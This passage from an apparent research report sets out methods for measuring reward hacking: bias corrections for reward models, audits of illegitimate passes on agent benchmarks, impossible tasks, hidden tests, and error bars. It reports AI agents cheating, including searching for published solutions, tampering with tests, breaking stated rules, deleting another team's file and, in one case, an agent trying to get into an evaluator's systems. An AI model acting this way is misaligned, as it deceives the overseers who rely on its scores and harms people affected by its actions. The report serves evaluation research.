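|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
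| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers classify the λ = 8 models as cases of harmful substitution. They apply another label, audit sensitivity, when the result depends on which answers they used to design the correction.

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of answers. They might check that the model's scores no longer rise with answer length and that it still prefers the answers people preferred. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from an audit set can reliably tell apart successful correction, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

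The reason is that training starts from a particular model's habits, and the audit set need not contain any information about them. The proof uses a simple case in which features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing the reward for length then changes the average of any other feature by

−(weight on length / strength of the drift penalty) × covariance with length,

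where the covariance describes how the feature and length vary together in the starting model's answers. If its confident answers tend to be short, the covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the model more confident.

Suppose the ratio in brackets is 1, we measure every feature in standard deviations, and true performance is accuracy. The same correction then affects four starting models differently.

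| Covariance of length with accuracy | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |
| +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is identical too.

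Such covariances occur in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to the forum posts collected by Cheng and colleagues, in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although there was no significant change in it in the training experiment.

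Tests that compare only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every reward score leaves the rankings the same, but it affects training as if the developer had doubled the penalty on drift. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore change the trained model without changing the reward model's ranking accuracy.

Audit scores can still be informative, even though the theorem rules out certainty. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, the accuracy of ten reward models on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation with the quality of the models optimised against them of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A high score is a reason to run a training test, which is the only way to see how good the trained model will be.

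A second theorem states that it is sufficient to optimise one model against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then measure true performance and every listed spurious feature in both models' answers. The theorem follows almost directly from how the classes are defined, and it assumes a measure of true performance and a complete list of spurious features. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a best-of-n test or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting models, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

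When true performance falls, one suggestion is to repeat the test with only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some smaller correction improves performance, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful, as a length correction would if longer answers really were more complete.

Even these tests cover only the features on the list, and they compare only averages. If a correction makes half of the answers more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount, the average stays the same and the test shows no change.

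### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates how reward scores rise with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal calculations. A small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest, with and without each correction.

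On general requests, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all the answers. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For four of the five reward models, the within-prompt correlation was negative after calibration, so they now tended to score shorter answers higher.

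This can happen because some questions need longer answers than others. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to recipes, which are long, and low scores to one-line facts, but length does not affect its scores among answers to the same question. Across all questions, longer answers score higher. Subtracting that trend makes the reward model favor shorter answers to the same recipe request, a bias it did not have before.

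The effects on the chosen answers were small. Answers chosen after calibration won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with those chosen before it. The win rate was significantly above half for two reward models and significantly below half for two others. With one reward model, calibration also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. The internal correction raised the win rate for four of the five reward models and lowered it to 46.2% for the other. Lamparth and Fein had helped develop the internal correction and did not tune the strength of the calibration, so the comparison between the two methods is less informative than the fact that each failed with at least one reward model.

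The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes only from the re-test. Twelve reported better results from the optimised model but did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on the trained model's performance. None of the 30 reported everything needed to show that a correction had succeeded, and none measured confidence in the trained model's answers.

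These numbers reflect missing measurements more than failed corrections, since many of the 25 works without a recorded fall may describe methods that work well. Some classifications are also debatable. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, and in one setting the win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to about 45%. They described the fall as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

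### Why the effect of a training change is not a share of the gain

An ablation shows what would happen if developers changed the training, which they often need to know, but it doesn't necessarily show how much of an existing gain came from the part they changed. The RLCD experiments by Singhal and colleagues illustrate the difference, because they allow three estimates of the role of length in the same training.

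The ordinarily trained model won 63% of comparisons with the starting model, or 0.53 in log-odds. The model trained with the length-only reward won 64%, or 0.58, reproducing 108% of that gain. When the researchers penalised length instead, the resulting model won 44% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained model. The penalty therefore lost 0.24 in log-odds, about 45% of the gain. The researchers also compared the reward scores of answers of similar length and found that 27% of the rise in reward remained, which leaves 73% attributable to length.

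The estimates differ because they measure different things. The length-only result measures the effect of rewarding length alone, including the effect of the descriptive detail that came with longer answers. The penalty removed only 22 of the 35 tokens that ordinary training had added, and the model could still increase its reward in other ways. The 73% is based on the reward model's scores, while the other two figures are based on comparisons by simulated annotators. None of the three shows how much of the gain was exploitation, since some of the added length may have been useful.

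An ablation can mislead when the retrained model substitutes one way of exploiting raters for another. Suppose a new version wins 58% of comparisons only because its answers are padded. The developer retrains it without any reward for length, and the retrained model also wins 58%, but because it sounds more confident. The developer might conclude that length contributed nothing, although it produced the entire original gain. Cutting the padding from the original version's answers and having them rated again would reveal the mistake, because it tests the answers that won the original comparisons.

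## Counting illegitimate passes on automatically graded tasks

Developers often grade the work of AI agents with automatic tests instead of ratings, but an agent may pass a test without doing the task. Suppose a user asks for a program that converts amounts of dried yeast into fresh yeast, and three tests each check one amount. A program that only stores the three expected answers passes all three tests but is useless for any other amount.

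An *illegitimate pass* is a run that passes the check by a route the task did not allow. The *pass rate* is the share of all runs that pass, and the *solve rate* is the share that pass legitimately, so

illegitimate share of passes = (pass rate − solve rate) / pass rate.

Researchers usually call such behaviour cheating or reward hacking, whether or not the model was aiming at its grader.

### Reading the runs

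To find the solve rate, auditors read the record of each successful run, including the commands and their output, and classify the run by rules written in advance. The rules must settle borderline cases, such as whether an agent may search the web for a general technique but not for the solution to the task. If the auditors also read failed runs, they learn how often the agent tried a shortcut that did not work.

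Two auditors should classify the same sample independently. Suppose they read 100 successful runs and each flags 20, of which 15 are the same. They agree on 90 runs, but two people who each flagged 20 runs at random would already agree on 68 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

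The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both auditors missed. The second auditor found 15 of the first auditor's 20 cases, or 75%. If she finds 75% of all cases and every flag is correct, her 20 flags imply about 27 illegitimate passes, two more than the 25 that at least one auditor flagged. The true number is probably higher, because a well-hidden shortcut is hard for both to see.

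Reading thousands of long runs by hand is slow, so large audits usually start with an AI judge. Reviewers at NIST, the US standards agency, confirmed every case of successful cheating that their tool detected, but warned that the tool could have missed others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its AI monitor against cases that people had identified, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Asking the agent cannot replace these checks, because the models that AISI questioned did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

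### Twenty-two models on security puzzles

In July, the security company Dreadnode published a large audit of this kind, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each task once under each of three sets of instructions. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs but excluded 23 from the analysis because one model had barely acted under one set of instructions.

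An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each run first. A program then searched every record for suspicious patterns, the judge reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The program was necessary because the judge tended to overlook shortcuts in records of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. The researchers did not test the judge's accuracy separately. The judge was also one of the 22 models in the study and had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. That ranking may well be accurate, but a judge from another company would have made it more convincing.

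| Instructions about cheating | Pass rate | Solve rate | Illegitimate share of passes | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| List of banned actions, with automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

When agents were given no instructions about cheating, 78 of the 210 passes were illegitimate. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them legitimately. Nearly all the cheating was searching the web for published solutions. The strictest instructions cut the number of runs with such searches from 161 to 25, but the number in which the agent looked for the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, the agent referred to the rule and then broke it.

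An earlier audit of Cybench found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a published solution even if it returned nothing, and in the first condition nobody had told the models not to search. A run therefore counted as an illegitimate pass even if the search failed and the agent then demonstrated the tested ability by solving the puzzle itself.

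### Why subtraction can understate competence

The solve rate counts every illegitimate pass as a failure, but an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. To find out, an analyst has to close the shortcut, for example by moving the answer out of the agent's reach, and run the task again. In this constructed example, the two methods lead to different conclusions about whether a new version is better.

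| Out of 100 tasks | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Illegitimate passes | 0 | 25 | +25 |
| Legitimate passes, by subtraction | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Passes with the shortcut closed | 40 | 50 | +10 |

By subtraction, the new version is worse than the old one. The rerun reveals that it can solve 15 of the 25 disputed tasks properly, so half of the 20-point gain is real. In general,

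competence = solve rate + r × (pass rate − solve rate),

where r is the share of illegitimately passed tasks that the model can solve without the shortcut. Subtraction assumes that r is 0, and the raw pass rate assumes that it is 1. In the example it is 0.6. The formula leaves out runs in which the agent wasted its time on a shortcut that failed. If some of those also succeed in the rerun, competence can even exceed the original pass rate.

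Dreadnode's figures contain a similar disagreement. With no instructions about cheating, GPT-5.5 passed nine more tasks than GPT-5.4 (19 against 10) but solved 13 more legitimately (15 against 2). Under the strictest instructions, it solved nine more (16 against 7). Subtracting illegitimate passes in the first condition therefore seems to exaggerate the improvement, because it gives GPT-5.4 no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly. Two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so this comparison is only suggestive. The evidence is clearer for Claude Opus 4.8, whose legitimate solves rose from 8 to 20 when the instructions asked for legitimate solutions.

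The hardest tasks probably have a lower r. Forty of the 78 illegitimate passes came from five tasks that no model solved legitimately in the first condition. Under the strictest instructions, models produced nine legitimate solutions in total to two of these tasks and none to the other three.

Legitimate solves rose by 42 between the first condition and the strictest one. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected effort into real problem-solving, but that cannot explain the whole rise. Fifteen of the extra solves came from two cryptography tasks on which only four runs had involved any cheating, so at least 11 must have come from chance or from some other effect of the instructions. A good rerun keeps the instructions the same and repeats each task several times in both the original environment and a version with the shortcut closed.

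Closing every shortcut is difficult. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on tasks with realistic opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Hardening the environments reduced exploits by 87.7%, but some remained, so some auditing is still necessary afterwards. The agents also have to work separately, because runs with a shared record are not independent tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

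If the tasks cannot be rerun, how illegitimate passes are counted can determine the result. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the disputed runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

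### Tasks that nobody can pass legitimately

An analyst can avoid most of this reading by giving agents tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written description. For instance, if the description implies that a function should return 2, the altered test expects 3. The agents' instructions give the description priority over the tests, so every pass is illegitimate and the pass rate is the cheating rate.

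An AI model altered the tests to make the problems impossible, but some alterations failed to do so. For problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, the researchers checked that neither the original correct solution nor an unchanged program could pass the altered tests. This check removed 8.8% of the problems that had one altered test.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the remaining SWE-bench problems of this type, but only 2.9% of similar problems from LiveCodeBench, which are shorter and self-contained. On LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest instructions told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so cheating under them partly reflects contradictory orders. Letting agents stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the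 contradictory SWE-bench problems from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In the approval equation, the pass rate on impossible tasks gives f, the share of wrong work that the evaluator approves. If this rate also applied to ordinary tasks that the model cannot solve, and the tests accepted every correct solution, accuracy would be (A − f) / (1 − f). The models that Zhong and colleagues tested passed an average of 83% of the original SWE-bench problems and 38% of the contradictory ones, so under these assumptions their accuracy would be 73%. The real figure may be higher, because an agent has more reason to cheat on an impossible task, where honest work never succeeds, than on one that is merely hard.

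AISI once accidentally created an impossible task by setting up a security evaluation incorrectly. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

A newer method, used in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), plants shortcuts in tasks that can still be solved honestly and automatically detects whether an agent uses them. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it does not include others the designers failed to notice.

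### Hidden tests

On ordinary programming tasks, the evaluator can hide some of the tests. The program with three stored yeast conversions would fail a hidden test of a fourth amount. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares this method with an AI judge, a detector for edited test files and human review. *EvilGenie* withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

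The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A program written in good faith can also fail a hidden test because of a bug, so a failure does not prove that the agent cheated. But measuring a gain does not require knowing why a program failed. If a new version passes the visible tests 12 points more often than the old one but passes all the tests only 4 points more often, then 8 points of the gain come from programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

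Hiding every test is a stronger measure. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable problems. Part of that drop may come from losing useful information rather than losing exploits, because an honest agent can use the tests to work out what the user wants. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored scores on the original problems, though agents could still write programs that recognise the test cases.

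### How much current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

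| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the last two is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

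These figures include bad conduct that need not raise a test score, such as deleting another team's file, so they are not shares of illegitimate passes. Cheating rates also vary widely between sets of tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks. In Dreadnode's study, the same model tried to cheat in 30% of runs without instructions about cheating and in 4% under the strictest instructions. An analyst therefore cannot use a rate from the tracker to correct a score on another benchmark.

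The tracker can still show which way a comparison is likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5. If that is also true on a benchmark where cheating helps a model pass, the difference between their pass rates understates the newer model's improvement.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that engineers had already screened for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features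 that nobody had requested.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass those without luck or inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models did have inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the description left out. It apparently remembered the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got its own models and models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of the original solutions from memory. An audit of the agent's actions will usually miss such a pass, because the agent does nothing forbidden during the run.

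Such knowledge can raise t, the approval rate for correct work in the three-term equation. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct in both the old and new versions of a model, but the new version is better at guessing which function names the tests expect. If t rises from 80% to 90%, the pass rate rises by 7 points with no increase in correct solutions.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken, while engineers found 34.1%. Some tests reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

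Scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the leading model passed every sound task, 8 to 14 points of its 80.3% must have come from broken ones, depending on whose count of broken tasks is used. The audit does not establish how many of those passes were incomplete work and how many were complete solutions that also met the unstated requirements.

Instead of relying on tests, evaluators can ask whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would accept the change into the project. A maintainer can approve a correct fix that uses an unexpected function name and reject a program that merely stores the test answers. But this makes the evaluator a person again, or an AI judge that imitates one, and either may trust a confident explanation or miss an error that takes an hour to find. To reduce these risks, the maintainer could judge the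 code without seeing the agent's summary of it, and hidden tests could then check the changes the maintainer accepts.

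## Combining the estimates into one report

An analyst who applies several of these procedures to one gain gets several partial answers. The invented example from the three-term equation can illustrate them all. In it, a new assistant's approval rises from 60.0% to 71.5%. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the approval rate of its correct answers from 80% to 85%, and that of its wrong answers from 40% to 55%. The equation attributes 1.75 of the 11.5 points to the competence term, 2.6 to the correct-approval term and 7.1 to the false-approval term. All further results for this assistant are also invented.

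### How much of the split could be chance

Suppose each version answered 250 questions, ignoring the fractions of an answer that these percentages imply. If the two versions answered different questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(0.50 × 0.50/250 + 0.55 × 0.45/250) = 4.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from −3.7 to 13.7 points, so the 5-point gain in accuracy is not established.

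Using the same questions for both versions narrows this interval. Suppose only the new version is right on 12.5% of questions and only the old one on 7.5%. The standard error is then √((0.20 − 0.05²)/250), or 2.8 points, and the interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which here would be 3.2 points. The paired standard error can be smaller when the two versions are closely related.

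Uncertainty is harder to calculate for the three terms because they multiply shares from different subsets of the answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average but useful for complicated estimates like these. The analyst draws 250 questions at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps both versions' answers, reference labels and ratings. The analyst recalculates c, t, f and the three terms, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each term as its interval.

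The table approximates what this would give, assuming that the two ratings on a question are unrelated once correctness is taken into account.

| Percentage points | Estimate | 250 different questions each | Same 250 questions | Same 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 11.5 | 3.2 to 19.8 | 3.6 to 19.4 | 8.7 to 14.3 |
| Rise in accuracy | 5.0 | −3.7 to 13.7 | −0.5 to 10.5 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
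| Competence term | 1.75 | −1.3 to 4.8 | −0.2 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Correct-approval term | 2.6 | −2.2 to 7.5 | −2.2 to 7.5 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| False-approval term | 7.1 | 1.1 to 13.1 | 1.1 to 13.2 | 5.0 to 9.3 |

Under this assumption, pairing narrows the first three intervals but not the last two. In practice it would narrow those two a little, because some topics make raters more lenient towards both versions.

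To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change in accuracy of size δ, when the versions differ in correctness on a share q of the questions, the analyst needs about

n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²

questions. For δ = 0.05 and q = 0.20, that is 620, compared with about 1,560 for each version if they answer different questions. A similar calculation gives roughly 370 questions for the false-approval term and 1,700 for the correct-approval term. The term that is hardest to interpret is therefore also the most expensive to measure. At three minutes per answer, 1,700 questions would take raters 170 hours.

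Sampling several answers to each question also reduces chance variation. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But each extra answer must be scored, so this suits an automatic reference measure better than human ratings.

f is hard to estimate for strong models because they give few wrong answers. A model that is 90% accurate gives only 25 wrong answers to 250 questions. If raters approve none of them, both the usual formula and the bootstrap estimate f as zero with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval for small samples. The Wilson interval here runs from 0% to 13%.

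### Errors that more questions do not remove

These calculations treat every question as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a model on sets of 100 mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates.

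If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 250 questions are five each from 50 users, with ρ = 0.1. The factor is then 1.4, so the questions carry as much information as about 180 unrelated ones. The bootstrap should draw whole users instead of single questions, though this still works poorly with few groups. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 85% of the time. Ratings also come in groups, since each rater judges many answers.

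The choice of AI judge adds uncertainty that adding more questions doesn't reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In one of them, a safety test, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would have helped more than adding questions, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

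An interval also doesn't account for bias. In one example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. A correction that assumed the judge made the same errors on both models put Gemma behind by 33.0 points, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers.

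An inexpensive check is to compare a model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in a related setting. The analyst collects two sets of answers from the old version, has both rated, and runs the whole split on them. Every term should be close to zero. If the intervals exclude zero much more often than one time in twenty, they are too narrow.

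### Four more tests of the same gain

Suppose the developer has the full results for 2,000 questions, and they match the estimates above. If both versions make the same kinds of error, exploitation accounts for at least the 7.1 points of the false-approval term. Auditors who have not seen the ratings check the errors and find the same mix of glaring and subtle ones in each version. It is still unclear whether the 2.6 points of the correct-approval term also count as exploitation, which could raise the total to 9.75.

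The developer first asks raters with sources and plenty of time to judge a random sample of the same answers. They approve 92% of the old version's correct answers and 12% of its wrong ones, compared with 93% and 15% for the new version. Overall approval rises from 52.0% to 57.9%, a gain of 5.9 points instead of the 11.5 found with hurried raters. The competence term grows to 3.95 points, while the false-approval term shrinks to 1.4. This supports treating the original false-approval term as the hurried raters' error.

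The informed raters' verdicts do not show whether the correct-approval term reflects real improvement or exploitation of rater weaknesses. The informed raters accepted nearly all of the old version's correct answers, so the hurried raters had been rejecting some of them by mistake. The new version might have reduced those mistakes through clearer explanations or through a more confident tone.

A style adjustment is suggestive but no more conclusive. Adjusting for length and confident wording reduces the gain in log-odds from 0.51 to 0.21 overall, and from 0.35 to 0.10 among correct answers. Most of the increased approval of correct answers therefore went to longer and more confident ones, but those answers may also have explained the most.

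In the rewrite test, a language model removes padding and confident phrases from the new version's answers but keeps the explanations, and a second rewrite serves as a control. Hurried raters approve 82% of the stripped correct answers, down from 85%, and 45% of the stripped wrong ones, down from 55%. So three points of the five-point rise in t depended on wording that helped wrong answers even more. With the equation's average weights, those three points account for 0.525 × 3, or about 1.6, of the term's 2.6 points. Counting them as exploitation raises the lower end of its range from 7.1 to 8.7 points and leaves the upper end at 9.75.

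That improvement is uncertain. If the raters of the stripped and control versions disagree on 20% of the 1,100 correct answers, the three-point drop has a margin of error of 2.6 points. The 1.6 points could then be as little as 0.2, which would put the lower end of the range back at 7.3.

Finally, the developer retrains the assistant without any reward for length or confidence. The new version is 56% accurate, and raters approve 84% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 66.8%. This result is the most useful for deciding what to release, because accuracy did not fall. But it does not show that wording contributed only one point of the five-point rise in t, because retraining may have raised approval in another way, such as by improving the assistant's explanations.

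### Why the shares must not be added

Each procedure yields a percentage that could pass for "the share of the gain due to exploitation".

| Figure | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| False-approval term | 62% |
| Reduction with informed raters | 49% |
| Reduction after style adjustment, in log-odds | 59% |
| Reduction after stripping the wording | 53% |
| Reduction after retraining | 41% |

The five figures total 264%. They overlap because the same approvals of padded, wrong answers contribute to all of them. They also measure different things, such as how other raters would have judged these answers or what another training run would have produced. The rewrite test could subdivide the correct-approval term only because it used the same answers and the same kind of rater, and split a quantity that the equation had already defined.

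Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they ask how a drug works. In *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction*, Colhoun, Lincoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial of 17,604 people in which the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%. Analysed one at a time, a smaller waist appeared to explain 64.0% of the benefit, lower inflammation 42.1%, lower blood sugar 29.0% and lower weight 19.5%. The separate estimates for all twelve factors add up to 235%. The twelve factors together explained 31.4%, with an interval from −30.1% to 143.6%.

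People who lose weight also tend to lose inches from their waist, so adding separate estimates of the benefit from each counts some of it twice. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found in simulations that separate estimates add up correctly when the factors do not cause one another, but double-count when they do. Style features such as length and headings are rarely independent in this way, so adding their separate estimates would usually double-count too.

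Methods can still support one another without their estimates being added or averaged, which epidemiologists call triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) requires methods that address the same question and have unrelated biases, preferably in opposite directions, and asks researchers to state those directions openly. In the constructed case, the style adjustment probably overstates exploitation, because long answers also contain useful content. The informed raters probably understate it, because they share some of the hurried raters' weaknesses and give more credit for each extra correct answer. Both estimates of exploitation's share are still large, and together they are better evidence than either alone. Three style adjustments with different lists of features would not count as triangulation, because they would all rely on the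 same votes and could share the same confounding.

### When the methods disagree

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, as long as the analyst does not simply pick the method with the preferred answer.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and accuracy rise, and the gain grows with informed raters | Mostly real improvement | Examine answers that raters and reference both accept |
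| Approval rises, accuracy is flat, and the gain shrinks with informed raters | Mostly exploitation | Check that the model had the information it needed, then rewrite answers |
| Approval rises, accuracy is flat, and the gain persists with informed raters | A benefit the reference misses, or a weakness all raters share | Test what readers learn; plant known errors |
| Accuracy rises but approval does not | Raters cannot see the improvement | Improve the explanations and collect new ratings |
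| Style adjustment removes the gain, but rewriting hardly changes it | Length goes along with useful content | Assign lengths before the model answers |
| Rewriting removes the gain, but retraining does not | The retrained model found another way to please raters | Rewrite the retrained model's answers |
| AI judges agree with one another but not with people | The judges share an error | Have informed people rate a sample |
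| General scores hold, but scores on the trained task fall | Exploitation limited to that task | Apply a reference measure to that task |

The fourth pattern appeared when Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. The last one appears in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where models that had learned to exploit a biased judge did worse than cleanly trained ones on tests from their own domain. Some of them barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general test, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

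Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence of real improvement if training used several of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average verdict of four evaluators, and the model still appeared to find strategies that worked on all of them.

Two kinds of rating can also conflict when the raters come from the same pool. Yang and colleagues had lawyers mark legal work against detailed criteria and also choose the better piece in each pair. The choices closely matched the intended order of quality (average rank correlation 0.908), but the marks hardly matched it (0.150). The better pieces were almost always longer, so some of the gap between the two methods may reflect a preference for length.

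Sometimes even the true score cannot separate exploitation from honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes an agent that had to reconcile a set of orders and was scored on the share it marked complete within a list it chose itself. Three scripted episodes, one of them an honest failure, had the same score and the same true progress, so the gap between score and progress was also the same. The episodes could be distinguished by recalculating the score with the suspected trick undone, for example by putting back orders that the agent had left off its list. A fall in the recalculated score shows that the trick had raised the original.

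### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the split and see which choices affect it. The core of a report on the constructed case could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard of competence | The answer is correct; presentation earns no credit |
| Evaluator | Human raters with three minutes per answer, approving or rejecting |
| Reference measure | Experts without a time limit, plus their estimated error rates for each version |
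| Sample | The same 2,000 questions for both versions; intervals from a bootstrap by question |
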